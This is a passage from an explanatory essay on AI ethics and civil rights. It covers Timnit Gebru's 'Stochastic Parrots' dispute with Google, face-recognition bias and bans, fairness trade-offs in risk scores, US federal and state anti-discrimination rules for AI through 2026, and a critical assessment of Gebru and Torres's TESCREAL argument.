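By 2020 Gebru was at Google, where she and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender et al., 2021) questioned the race to build ever larger language models, the kind of AI that later powered ChatGPT. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to their probability, without understanding them.

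"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" discussed who benefits from large language models and who bears their environmental harm. It noted that climate change threatens the Maldives with flooding, but nobody was building large models in Dhivehi, the country's language. The paper also argued that text from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, that English text overrepresents white supremacist and misogynistic views, and that a model trained on it may amplify those views. It proposed that developers collect only as much text as they could document.

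The paper cites an estimate that training one model emitted 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tons a year for an average person. But that estimate covers a procedure that searches through many possible designs and uses an unusually large amount of computation. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) also gives the figure for training Google's model BERT once, which was more than 400 times smaller. Bender and colleagues were wrong to doubt that larger models were a promising direction, since scaling them up produced much more capable AI. Their points about undocumented data and who bears the burdens don't depend on that prediction.

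Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces her account and one by Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Dean wrote that the paper had ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias, and that the company's reviewers had received it one day before the deadline instead of two weeks. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. Her managers then refused to tell her who had criticized it and offered only to read her the feedback from a confidential document.

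Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions for staying. Dean said she had asked for the reviewers' names and exact comments, and that Google refused and accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had asked to discuss a leaving date after her vacation, and that Google cut off her email before she returned. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest within days.

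In her last message to colleagues, Gebru told them to stop writing documents about diversity and seek outside pressure on the company instead. She cited the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had first forced technology companies to publish staff diversity figures. Many AI ethics researchers concluded from her disputed departure that a company would not tolerate research criticizing its main product. One departure is limited evidence for that, but it helps explain why Gebru founded DAIR outside the industry, and perhaps why she later attacked the ideology of catastrophic-risk advocates who remained close to the industry.

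### Black feminist thought and the study of technology

Buolamwini and Gebru described their method as "intersectional", a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In 1989 Crenshaw discussed a lawsuit by Black women whom General Motors had laid off. The company had hired white women and Black men. The court refused to consider race and sex together, so it did not recognize discrimination that affected only Black women. The Face++ results show the same pattern. Its program made almost no mistakes about darker-skinned men and relatively few about lighter-skinned women, so someone who checked only those two groups could have missed the 34.5 percent error rate for darker-skinned women.

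Another influence is the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who argued in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990) that Black women's experience is a source of knowledge that universities and other institutions tend to dismiss. DAIR's rule that research should start with the communities that technology affects most applies this idea. The idea is plausible for finding problems, since Buolamwini noticed a fault that the software's makers had missed. But the people affected may still be wrong about the cause or the remedy, and *Gender Shades* needed an ordinary statistical test to show how common the fault was.

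Scholars of science and technology studies add that machines embody the choices of the people who fund and build them. Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) calls technologies that reproduce racial inequality while appearing objective the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation. This idea is more radical than disparate impact. A civil-rights lawyer can win a case by finding a better hiring program, but someone who follows Benjamin may ask whether the company should have automated hiring at all.

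### Repairing systems or banning them

In 2018 Buolamwini and Gebru argued for repairing AI systems. They defined accountability as reporting a system's performance for each group and working to close the gaps, but did not take up consent or compensation. New York City has applied a similar idea to hiring software since 2023. Employers that use such software must commission an annual audit and publish the ratios used in the four-fifths rule, although the law sets no minimum ratio. In early 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide whether their software is covered.

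Campaigners for a ban on police face recognition think an accurate system can be as harmful as an inaccurate one. According to research that Buolamwini and Gebru cite, police face-recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and officers were more likely to search for African Americans in them. Better software would make that surveillance more effective and might not reduce the number of mistakes. If a program makes a tenth as many errors per search but the police use it ten times as often, they will wrongly identify as many people as before.

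San Francisco banned its agencies from using face recognition in 2019. The ACLU had helped build support with a 2018 test in which Amazon's software falsely matched photographs of 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a lower confidence setting than the company recommended for police work. The ACLU answered that it had used the default, as a police department might. The ACLU also represented Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police had arrested in front of his family after a false match. A 2024 settlement barred the city's police from arresting anyone on the basis of face recognition alone.

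The case for a ban is weaker for hiring software than for police surveillance. A company that gives up its software will return to human recruiters, who also discriminate and are harder to test. An auditor can run the same application through a program a thousand times, changing only the name, but can't do that with a recruiter. A ban on police surveillance, however, leaves the public with less surveillance rather than just a different kind.

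The organizations differ more in their methods than in their principles. The Leadership Conference, a coalition founded in 1950, lobbies the federal government on behalf of more than 200 groups. The ACLU goes to court. Color of Change, which began after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, organizes public campaigns against companies. The Algorithmic Justice League combines audits with advocacy and has supported both better testing and limits on face recognition.

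Technical fairness researchers often belong to none of these campaigns. They express ideas of fairness mathematically and study which ones a system can satisfy. They became more prominent after the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that software used to predict whether defendants would reoffend was biased against Black people. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely to have been labeled high-risk than white defendants who did not. The software's maker replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups.

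A program's high-risk labels can be correct equally often for two groups even if it wrongly labels people in one group more often. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in group A will reoffend and 20 of every 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in group A as high-risk, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 16 reoffend. In each group, the label is correct 80 percent of the time, and the program catches 80 percent of the people who will reoffend. But it wrongly labels 10 of the 50 people in group A who won't reoffend and only 4 of the 80 in group B, so those in group A are four times as likely to be mislabeled. Researchers have proved that an imperfect program can't equalize all of these measures when the groups' underlying rates differ.

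Someone therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters most, and they can't settle that with mathematics. A judge worried about jailing harmless people might choose differently from one worried about public safety. Campaigners for a ban instead conclude from the same result that courts shouldn't use such predictions to decide who goes to jail.

### From the Blueprint to "woke AI"

Civil-rights ideas reached the White House in October 2022, when President Biden's science office published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who studies race and science, led the work. The Blueprint proposed that people have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, notice and explanation of automated decisions, and access to a human alternative. Much of its content overlapped with the 2014 principles. It created no legal rights,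 but Biden signed an executive order in 2023 that directed federal agencies to act on some of the same concerns.

President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In April he told agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority they legally could. In July he signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). "Woke" is a mostly hostile term for left-wing views on race and gender.

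The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Google's Gemini model had this problem in February 2024, and the company apologized. Axios explains that developers had added guardrails against bias as quick fixes because retraining a model to remove its biases would have taken months. An instruction to show people of many races is a reasonable correction for a model that pictures every doctor as white, but it produces historically inaccurate images when someone asks for the founders.

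The order allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Companies can comply with the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A company that breaks the rule and fails to correct the problem can lose its contract and have to pay the cost of removing the model.

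*New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, an article on the conservative legal site Legal Insurrection, defends Trump's executive order as a way to keep government AI factual. Civil-rights advocates have also demanded accuracy and can accept that aim, but they disagree with the order's idea of neutrality. The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and counts unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that distort a model's answers. Whether systemic racism exists is partly a factual question, and a model that refused to discuss the evidence would not be neutral either.

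The order has less legal reach than its title suggests. It covers language models that the federal government buys, and it expressly advises the government to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. It does not cover a bank's lending software or a city's face-recognition system. But developers prefer to sell one version of a model to everyone, so a rule for federal purchases may affect what other customers get.

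### Anti-discrimination rules in late 2026

Federal agencies have since gone much further in opposing disparate impact itself. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, were unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would let an employer defend a practice by showing that it was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well. The office also presumes that aptitude tests are related to the job, although Duke Power lost *Griggs* partly over its use of such tests.

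The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October the EEOC sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are almost certainly the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its guidance on how employers use arrest and conviction records, a neutral criterion that affects racial groups differently. Littler, an employment law firm, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, which was similar to the year before and part of a longer decline.

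These decisions change what the government enforces, but they can't repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the disparate-impact provisions of 1991, courts don't have to accept the Justice Department's reading, and private citizens can still sue. In 2025 a federal judge allowed an age-discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applicants for many employers, to proceed as a collective action. But private suits are expensive, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how a program treated other applicants.

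Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment, and AI Law Tracker lists the amendment as in effect since January 1, 2026. The amendment prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating, so a worker doesn't need to prove that the employer intended to discriminate.

Colorado had gone further in 2024 with a law that required developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The law never took effect. A December 2025 order by President Trump singled it out as one that might force models to give false answers. The order also created a task force to sue states over their AI laws, Gage notes. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the Colorado law in April 2026. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act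 Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still on hold in October.

Colorado's replacement law applies from January 1, 2027, the same day as new California rules. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two for privacy professionals. Colorado covers software that materially influences an important decision about a person, such as one about a job, loan, housing or health care, even if a human makes the final choice. Organizations of every size must tell people that they use such software. After an unfavorable decision, they must explain the software's role, and the person can have factual errors corrected, but not scores or predictions. California covers only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and only software that replaces human judgment. These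 businesses must generally offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human. One exemption covers hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability, if they work and do not unlawfully discriminate.

Notice and explanation may help a rejected applicant discover that the software used the wrong salary or employment dates. She won't learn from them that it rejects women more often than men, which is the kind of problem *Griggs* addressed, because that requires data on all the applicants.

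Businesses have resisted even the narrower Colorado law. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted.

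### Objections to group-based fairness

The main conservative objection is that disparate-impact law causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An employer who fears a lawsuit over unequal results has a reason to equalize them, and the simplest way is to take race or sex into account. The Office of Legal Counsel calls the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". On this view the Constitution guarantees individuals equal treatment and doesn't guarantee groups equal outcomes.

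Employers do face this pressure. In 2004 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the city had violated Title VII, since it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate-impact law was compatible with equal protection.

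Defenders reply that employers have a lawful way to respond. To meet the four-fifths rule in the hiring example, the company could stop penalizing employment gaps for everyone, which would also help men who took time off. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited the alternative of lowering the passing score for women alone. An employer with unequal results can also keep a requirement that the job needs. For example, a moving company can test whether applicants can lift heavy furniture, even if more women fail. The reply is good but incomplete, because a company may find it cheaper to adjust its criteria until its results satisfy the rule than to defend a useful test in court.

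Conservatives also argue that unequal results often have causes outside the employer's control, such as unequal schooling. The Office of Legal Counsel's demand for stronger proof of causation reflects this concern. The 2014 coalition worried about the same inequalities and thought automated systems shouldn't add to them. The two sides could agree on the statistics and still disagree about how much responsibility an employer has for disadvantages that began elsewhere.

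Correcting for bias can make software less accurate, as critics also complain, but this depends on the fault being corrected. When companies fixed the errors reported in *Gender Shades*, their software became more accurate for darker-skinned women without having to become less accurate for anyone else. In the example about reoffending, equalizing the rate of wrongful labels would require the program to use different thresholds for the two groups or make more mistakes in one of them. That is a real drawback, and people who want to impose it should justify it.

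Libertarians start from freedom of contract, people's right to deal with whomever they choose. In *Forbidden Grounds* (1992), the legal scholar Richard Epstein argued for repealing most laws against discrimination by private employers in competitive markets. A company that turns away capable women leaves them for competitors to hire, and those competitors can then do better work at lower cost. Economists since Gary Becker have added that customers' and colleagues' prejudices can make discrimination profitable, in which case competition won't remove it.

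Shared software also weakens the libertarian argument, because competition helps a rejected applicant only if other employers judge her differently. If a hundred companies buy the same program, a fault in it can exclude her from all of them. Libertarians could respond that employers would switch to a better program, but an employer never sees how well the people it rejected would have performed, so it may not notice the fault.

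The argument from competition doesn't apply to the police, since a suspect can't choose another department. On face recognition, many libertarians therefore want the same warrant requirements and limits on government databases that civil-rights organizations asked for in 2014.

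## The TESCREAL argument and the replies to it

In 2021, Timnit Gebru criticized large language models mostly for their data and costs. She then turned to why companies wanted to build such general systems at all. In 2023, she and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies they hold responsible for that ambition. They published their full case in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024 as *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do more or less any intellectual task a person can.

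In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member of the movement from 2009 to 2019 and cites a ranking of the most prolific writers on existential risk that placed Torres sixth.

The argument has five premises:

1. The seven ideologies share founders, members and money.
2. They descend from Anglo-American eugenics and keep its discriminatory attitudes.
3. They share a utopian goal, a future of superhuman minds spread through space.
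4. That goal drives the race to build AGI.
5. The race harms marginalized people now.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should give up AGI and build systems for well-defined purposes. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they relied on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics. The definitions below mostly follow the educational group Globaia's digest of the paper.

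| Ideology | Central idea | People the paper links to it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan should grow without limit, through technology and free markets. | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon bring changes too fast for people to comprehend. | Ray Kurzweil |
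| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans and thinking machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI. | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good. | William MacAskill, Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority. | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

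### Shared people and money

The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation, Torres explains that they and Gebru couldn't mention Bostrom in their draft without listing his affiliations. He was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropians' mailing list, expected a singularity, knew Goertzel well and helped to found longtermism. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Their paper also names rich supporters of the ideologies or their vision of the future, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen. Jaiswal reports that, by the paper's count, these and other current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

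Bostrom is about the best example of someone who holds these beliefs together, and the overlap is smaller among people less central to the movements. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a 2024 reply in a magazine connected with effective altruism, objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan also considers cosmism nearly a synonym for extropianism, which would leave six ideologies. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is supposedly allied with cosmists, said, "I've never in my life met a cosmist."

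The list of donors has a similar problem. Their money adds up to a large total, but they have spent it against one another. Moskovitz funds much of the research on AI catastrophe, while Thiel calls some of the field's leaders legionnaires of the Antichrist, and Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the enemies in his manifesto.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh attacked the TESCREAL argument from the left. Hughes, a sociologist, directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which favors both human enhancement and a stronger welfare state. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), which appeared while Gebru and Torres's paper was still a draft, he and Sennesh accused the two of drawing connections the way conspiracy theorists do. That charge goes too far, because Gebru and Torres describe conferences, grants and friendships that the participants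 mostly never hid, and such ties can exist without a plot.

Hughes and Sennesh are more persuasive when they argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres ignore. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, two British scientists who in the 1920s imagined redesigned humans, were both Marxists. Natasha Vita-More, a veteran of the Extropians' list, won local office in Los Angeles in 1992 as a Green. Hughes and Sennesh share some of Gebru and Torres's objections to Silicon Valley's elites, but they want the left to have its own plans for new technology. They were still making this case in late 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

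### Descent from eugenics

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by influencing who had children. Francis Galton founded it in Victorian Britain, and American states later sterilized more than 60,000 people in its name. Early eugenicists expected results only over many generations. Genetic engineering later made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call the enthusiasm for this the second wave of eugenics.

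Transhumanism connects the two periods. Huxley, a biologist, popularized the word in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The modern movement took shape around 1990 and, unlike his society, leaves decisions to individuals and parents. Torres says that scholars uncontroversially classify the movement as "liberal eugenics", and some philosophers who defend the idea use that name. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses selecting embryos for intelligence. Gebru and Torres therefore have good evidence that eugenics and transhumanism are linked, through both people and ideas.

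Opponents of the comparison point out that a parent's choice is very different from a state's order to sterilize someone. Torres replies that liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That could happen if, for example, most parents in a city selected embryos for height or test scores and the others felt they had no real choice. But Torres's reply is a prediction about a future policy, and it doesn't show that people who want longer lives share the early eugenicists' contempt for the poor and disabled.

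Gebru and Torres say that this contempt did survive. Their evidence includes 1996 messages from the Extropians' list in which leading members ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that the press would call transhumanists neo-Nazis. Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, wrote the best-known message, which defended blunt speech. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and said he liked that sentence and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to illustrate how he expected other people to hear it.

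Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after learning that someone was searching the list's archives. He called the email disgusting, said it had not represented his views even when he wrote it, and described the slur as repulsive. He added that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care was unfair and could lead to differences in cognitive ability. He said he was no expert on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups and would leave that question to others. Many readers thought he had apologized for his language without withdrawing the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned the email. Bostrom later reported that an Oxford investigation had accepted his apology as sincere and concluded that he did not hold racist views.

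The email is strong evidence about one influential man in 1996 but weaker evidence about a movement. A collection of the list's worst messages can't show how common such opinions were. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's institute DAIR, says that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Supporting that claim would require a survey or a systematic sample. Existing surveys of effective altruists and rationalists find that most lean left, but political affiliation is a poor measure of prejudice.

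Other evidence includes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people have more children, among the risks to humanity's future. He wrote, though, that other developments would overtake this slow evolutionary process before it mattered. "The TESCREAL Bundle" also criticizes leading figures for citing Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*, with approval.

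The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score called PELTIV, for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value". According to the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, people earned points for IQ only if theirs was above 120, and those with an average IQ of 100 lost points. People who worked on poverty or climate change also got low values. A score that reduces a person's value for having an average IQ resembles the old eugenics, even though an employer may reasonably want clever staff. This is better evidence for the TESCREAL argument than claims about who influenced whom.

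### Whether ancestry carries politics with it

An idea can lose the politics of the people who first held it. Galton invented the statistical measure of correlation, and his followers Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher built much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics. *Gender Shades* uses statistics to compare groups of people, and nobody thinks that makes it eugenic. A critic who condemns a present belief for its origins has to show exactly what was passed on and that people still act on it. Huxley's presidency of a eugenics society doesn't meet that test, but the emphasis on IQ may.

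Anyone can also trace their opponents' ideas to an unwelcome source. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this to Gebru and Torres by arguing that their complaints about utopian religion echo Christian theological disputes of the early and middle 20th century. Even if that is right, it has no bearing on whether the complaints are true, and effective altruists can't consistently use this method while objecting to it.

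Descent from eugenics would not show that anyone is right-wing, either. Socialists and American Progressives supported eugenics, and the Catholic Church opposed it. In 1939 Huxley, Haldane and other scientists argued in a manifesto that nobody could compare people's hereditary worth until society gave everyone roughly equal opportunities. The libertarian connection comes from the Extropians, who would have regarded compulsory sterilization as a crime by the state.

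### The shared utopia

Torres explains the shared goal with arithmetic. Bostrom once estimated that the reachable universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> future people, most of them digital minds. An action that reduced the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would then yield 10<sup>18</sup> future lives in expectation, more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. By this calculation, the 1.3 billion people in severe poverty hardly count. Globaia's digest quotes Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind".

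Torres left the movement partly after reading about violent utopian movements of the 20th century. Many of these promised a paradise and held that good ends justify the means. Torres asks what people with these beliefs would refuse to do to reach a paradise of that size.

Brennan replies that hardly anyone bases a career on such tiny probabilities. People who work on AI risk mostly think the danger is large and near, and someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years doesn't need to appeal to digital descendants to justify working on it. Philosophers call the tiny-probability argument "Pascal's mugging" and mostly treat it as a paradox that a good theory should avoid. Brennan adds that longtermism could make climate change more important, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it causing extinction would matter enormously. Brennan thinks longtermists and Torres disagree mainly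 about the facts, above all how dangerous AI is.

That answers the charge that catastrophic-risk advocates must be indifferent to people alive today, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about means. Effective altruists call refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion "getting off the crazy train", and Brennan admits that they struggle to give a principled account of where to get off. Their restraint depends on good sense, as most people's does, but most people don't calculate with numbers like 10<sup>58</sup>. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's richest young donor, told an interviewer in 2022 that he would accept a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. He was later convicted of an enormous fraud, which effective altruists condemned.

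Brennan also accuses Torres of having a utopia, as longtermists do. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation and ending economic growth. Brennan, who depends on a cheap daily pill, asks what would happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. This is a fair objection to Torres's proposals, but it doesn't answer the criticism of longtermism, because both visions could be bad.

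### What drives the race to build AGI

Gebru and Torres have good evidence that these ideologies mattered at the start of AGI research. Goertzel, a transhumanist and cosmist, co-edited the first book on AGI and wanted machines that would surpass humanity. Gebru says that Shane Legg and the other founders of DeepMind held ideologies in the bundle. The company got early money from Thiel and Musk. OpenAI followed, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, most of it from Bankman-Fried. Few ordinary investors would have funded AGI research in the early 2010s, so the founders' and donors' convictions probably made a difference.

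The ambition is older than the movement, since the computer scientists who named the field in 1956 hoped to make a machine imitate every feature of intelligence. The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" for ignoring other strands in the history of AI. Torres answered that whether it is polemical depends on the reader, which hardly addresses the omitted history.

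Profit is the other rival explanation, and it has become stronger as the technology has improved. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, points out that SpaceX relied heavily on the promise of AGI or superintelligence when it sold shares to the public in June 2026. She considers the beliefs behind that promise cult-like. But an investor could buy the shares for profit without wanting to live forever, and a believer could buy them for both reasons. The remaining companies would still have customers and competitors if everyone who hoped for a posthuman future left the industry.

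Gebru and Torres allow for some of this. They say the ideologies drive the race even though many of the people in it don't hold them. This could make the theory impossible to disprove. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, had not belonged to the TESCREAL bundle. She attributes their later warnings of extinction to contact with people who did. Such contact may explain why they came to take the idea seriously, but both men have given technical reasons, and critics still have to answer those reasons, whoever first suggested them.

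### Harm to marginalized people

The paper's last premise is partly about engineering. In the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety. A hospital can check a program that finds tumors against thousands of X-rays with known diagnoses, but nobody can list every use to check for a program that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres also repeat Gebru's earlier objections about undocumented data and environmental harm, and add that this harm and the unsafe output fall hardest on marginalized groups.

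Workers are harmed too. Gebru cites Kenyans who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT. One said he lost his family because of the state he was in after five months of this work. She and Torres accuse companies of talking about "safety" and human-like machines to escape responsibility for such treatment.

Developers can reply that they test general models on large samples of tasks and restrict some uses. These measures give partial assurance, but they can't show how a model will behave in situations that nobody thought to test. Catastrophic-risk advocates make almost the same complaint, so on this point Gebru and Torres agree with many of the people they criticize.

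A narrow purpose doesn't prevent discrimination, however. The programs Gebru tested in *Gender Shades* had a single, well-defined task, and they still misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than anyone else. The narrow purpose made the failure easy to measure, which is better support for her argument for testing than for her argument about ideology. A company that underpays Kenyan contractors may simply want to save money. The harms would be just as serious if no one at the company had heard of eugenics, and the case for preventing them doesn't depend on the first four premises.

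### Three test cases

**Eliezer Yudkowsky** fits the label better than almost anyone. He has called himself a transhumanist, and his career ran from the Extropians' list through the Singularity Institute to LessWrong. The concept also explains why he doesn't oppose superhuman AI in principle, which his proposed treaty can obscure. He wants to stop it because nobody yet knows how to control it. As Brennan notes, Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, so the two could support the same ban but disagree about whether it should ever end.

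Marc Andreessen adopted the label himself. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) reports that his Twitter profile for a while read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". He may have been joking, and he likes to take up names that critics intended as insults, as he did with "Californian ideology". His beliefs are better evidence than his profile that the label fits. Brennan thinks that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. These assumptions help explain why Andreessen treats AI as more than another profitable product. His hostility to regulation follows from his views on markets and suits his investments, so the assumptions aren't needed to explain it.

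Torres says the two men's camps want the same future and differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In Religion News Service's *Is a Secular Religion Propelling the AI Race* (2026), Torres calls this a vicious family dispute among people "who share most everything else". A single name can cover such opponents. Historians call both sides of the Reformation Christian, and Brennan compares the camps' shared assumptions to the liberal democracy that Republicans and Democrats take for granted. But the disagreement about risk determines what each camp wants done, so a legislator who knows only that a witness is a "TESCREAList" can't tell whether the witness wants AI banned or subsidized.

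The hardest case for the TESCREAL concept is an effective altruist who works on global poverty, such as a woman who evaluates malaria charities, gives away a tenth of her salary and thinks talk of superintelligence is overblown. Gebru and Torres use "TESCREAList" for people who endorse any of the seven movements, which includes her, but she doesn't share the utopian goal and isn't helping to build AGI. Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when rationalists turn from reasoning to morality. That gets the history wrong for people like her, because the movement started with poverty.

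Gebru and Torres could answer that the problem extends beyond AI. Torres cites *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1980s book co-written by Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired many effective altruists. The book defends ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. This is a serious objection to Singer's ethics, but a person can learn from his argument about famine relief and still reject his argument about infants.

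The TESCREAL concept describes the institutions of effective altruism better than it describes members who work on malaria. A student who joins the movement to fight malaria will find that its main career-advice organization ranks AI at the top, and the PELTIV trial gave low values to people who worked on poverty. These facts show who had influence in the movement, and they suggest that members focused on malaria were outside the project the label describes.

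The TESCREAL label is most useful as intellectual history. It helps explain to outsiders why an argument about software regulation can involve immortality, digital minds and other galaxies, and why so many of the early founders and donors knew one another. It doesn't predict which party people support or which laws they want, and it poorly describes the many AI researchers who have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

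### How people use the label in 2025 and 2026

Torres has increasingly focused on the claim that some technologists would accept the end of humanity. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) begins with an interview in which Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should endure. He eventually said yes, then added that he wanted people to be able to transform their whole bodies. Torres compares this wish with the aims of early eugenicists, who wanted to change the makeup of the human species. Data & Society hosted Gebru and Torres with Anita Say Chan, whose book *Predatory Data* (2025) links eugenicists' methods of collecting data and making predictions to those of today's technology companies.

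Writers on religion have also discussed the argument. SSRC's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) considers Torres's view that belief in an age of superhuman AI is a "secular religion", invented by atheists whose lives lacked meaning. Brennan replies that atheists have long found meaning in improving this world, and that there is nothing sinister about it.

Other recent authors use the label more loosely. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026), an article in a London student newspaper, presents the seven ideologies as a chronological sequence that came out of Silicon Valley, although several began elsewhere. *Red Lines* (Wallens, 2026) argues that the industry's warnings of an AI apocalypse conceal reactionary aims, both among company chiefs and among former employees who call themselves whistleblowers. A chief executive may profit when investors believe that AI is immensely powerful, but an employee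 who resigns to criticize the company usually doesn't, so the claim needs separate evidence for each group.

Gebru and Torres have also said that the second Trump administration supports TESCREAL ideals, mainly because of its ties to Musk. But Mathur reports that on September 16, 2026, an X account linked to the Department of War posted a picture of Trump with the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country." If the seven ideologies form one political movement, it is difficult to explain how an administration can favor rapid AI development and despise effective altruists.

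Torres still thinks too few people know the concept. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, they complained that newspapers keep giving space to Bostrom and other members of the movement without explaining its worldview. A week later, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announced plans for a still unnamed "anti-TESCREAL institute". They were seeking money for it and hoped it would influence the young progressives who had just won seats in Congress.

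## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

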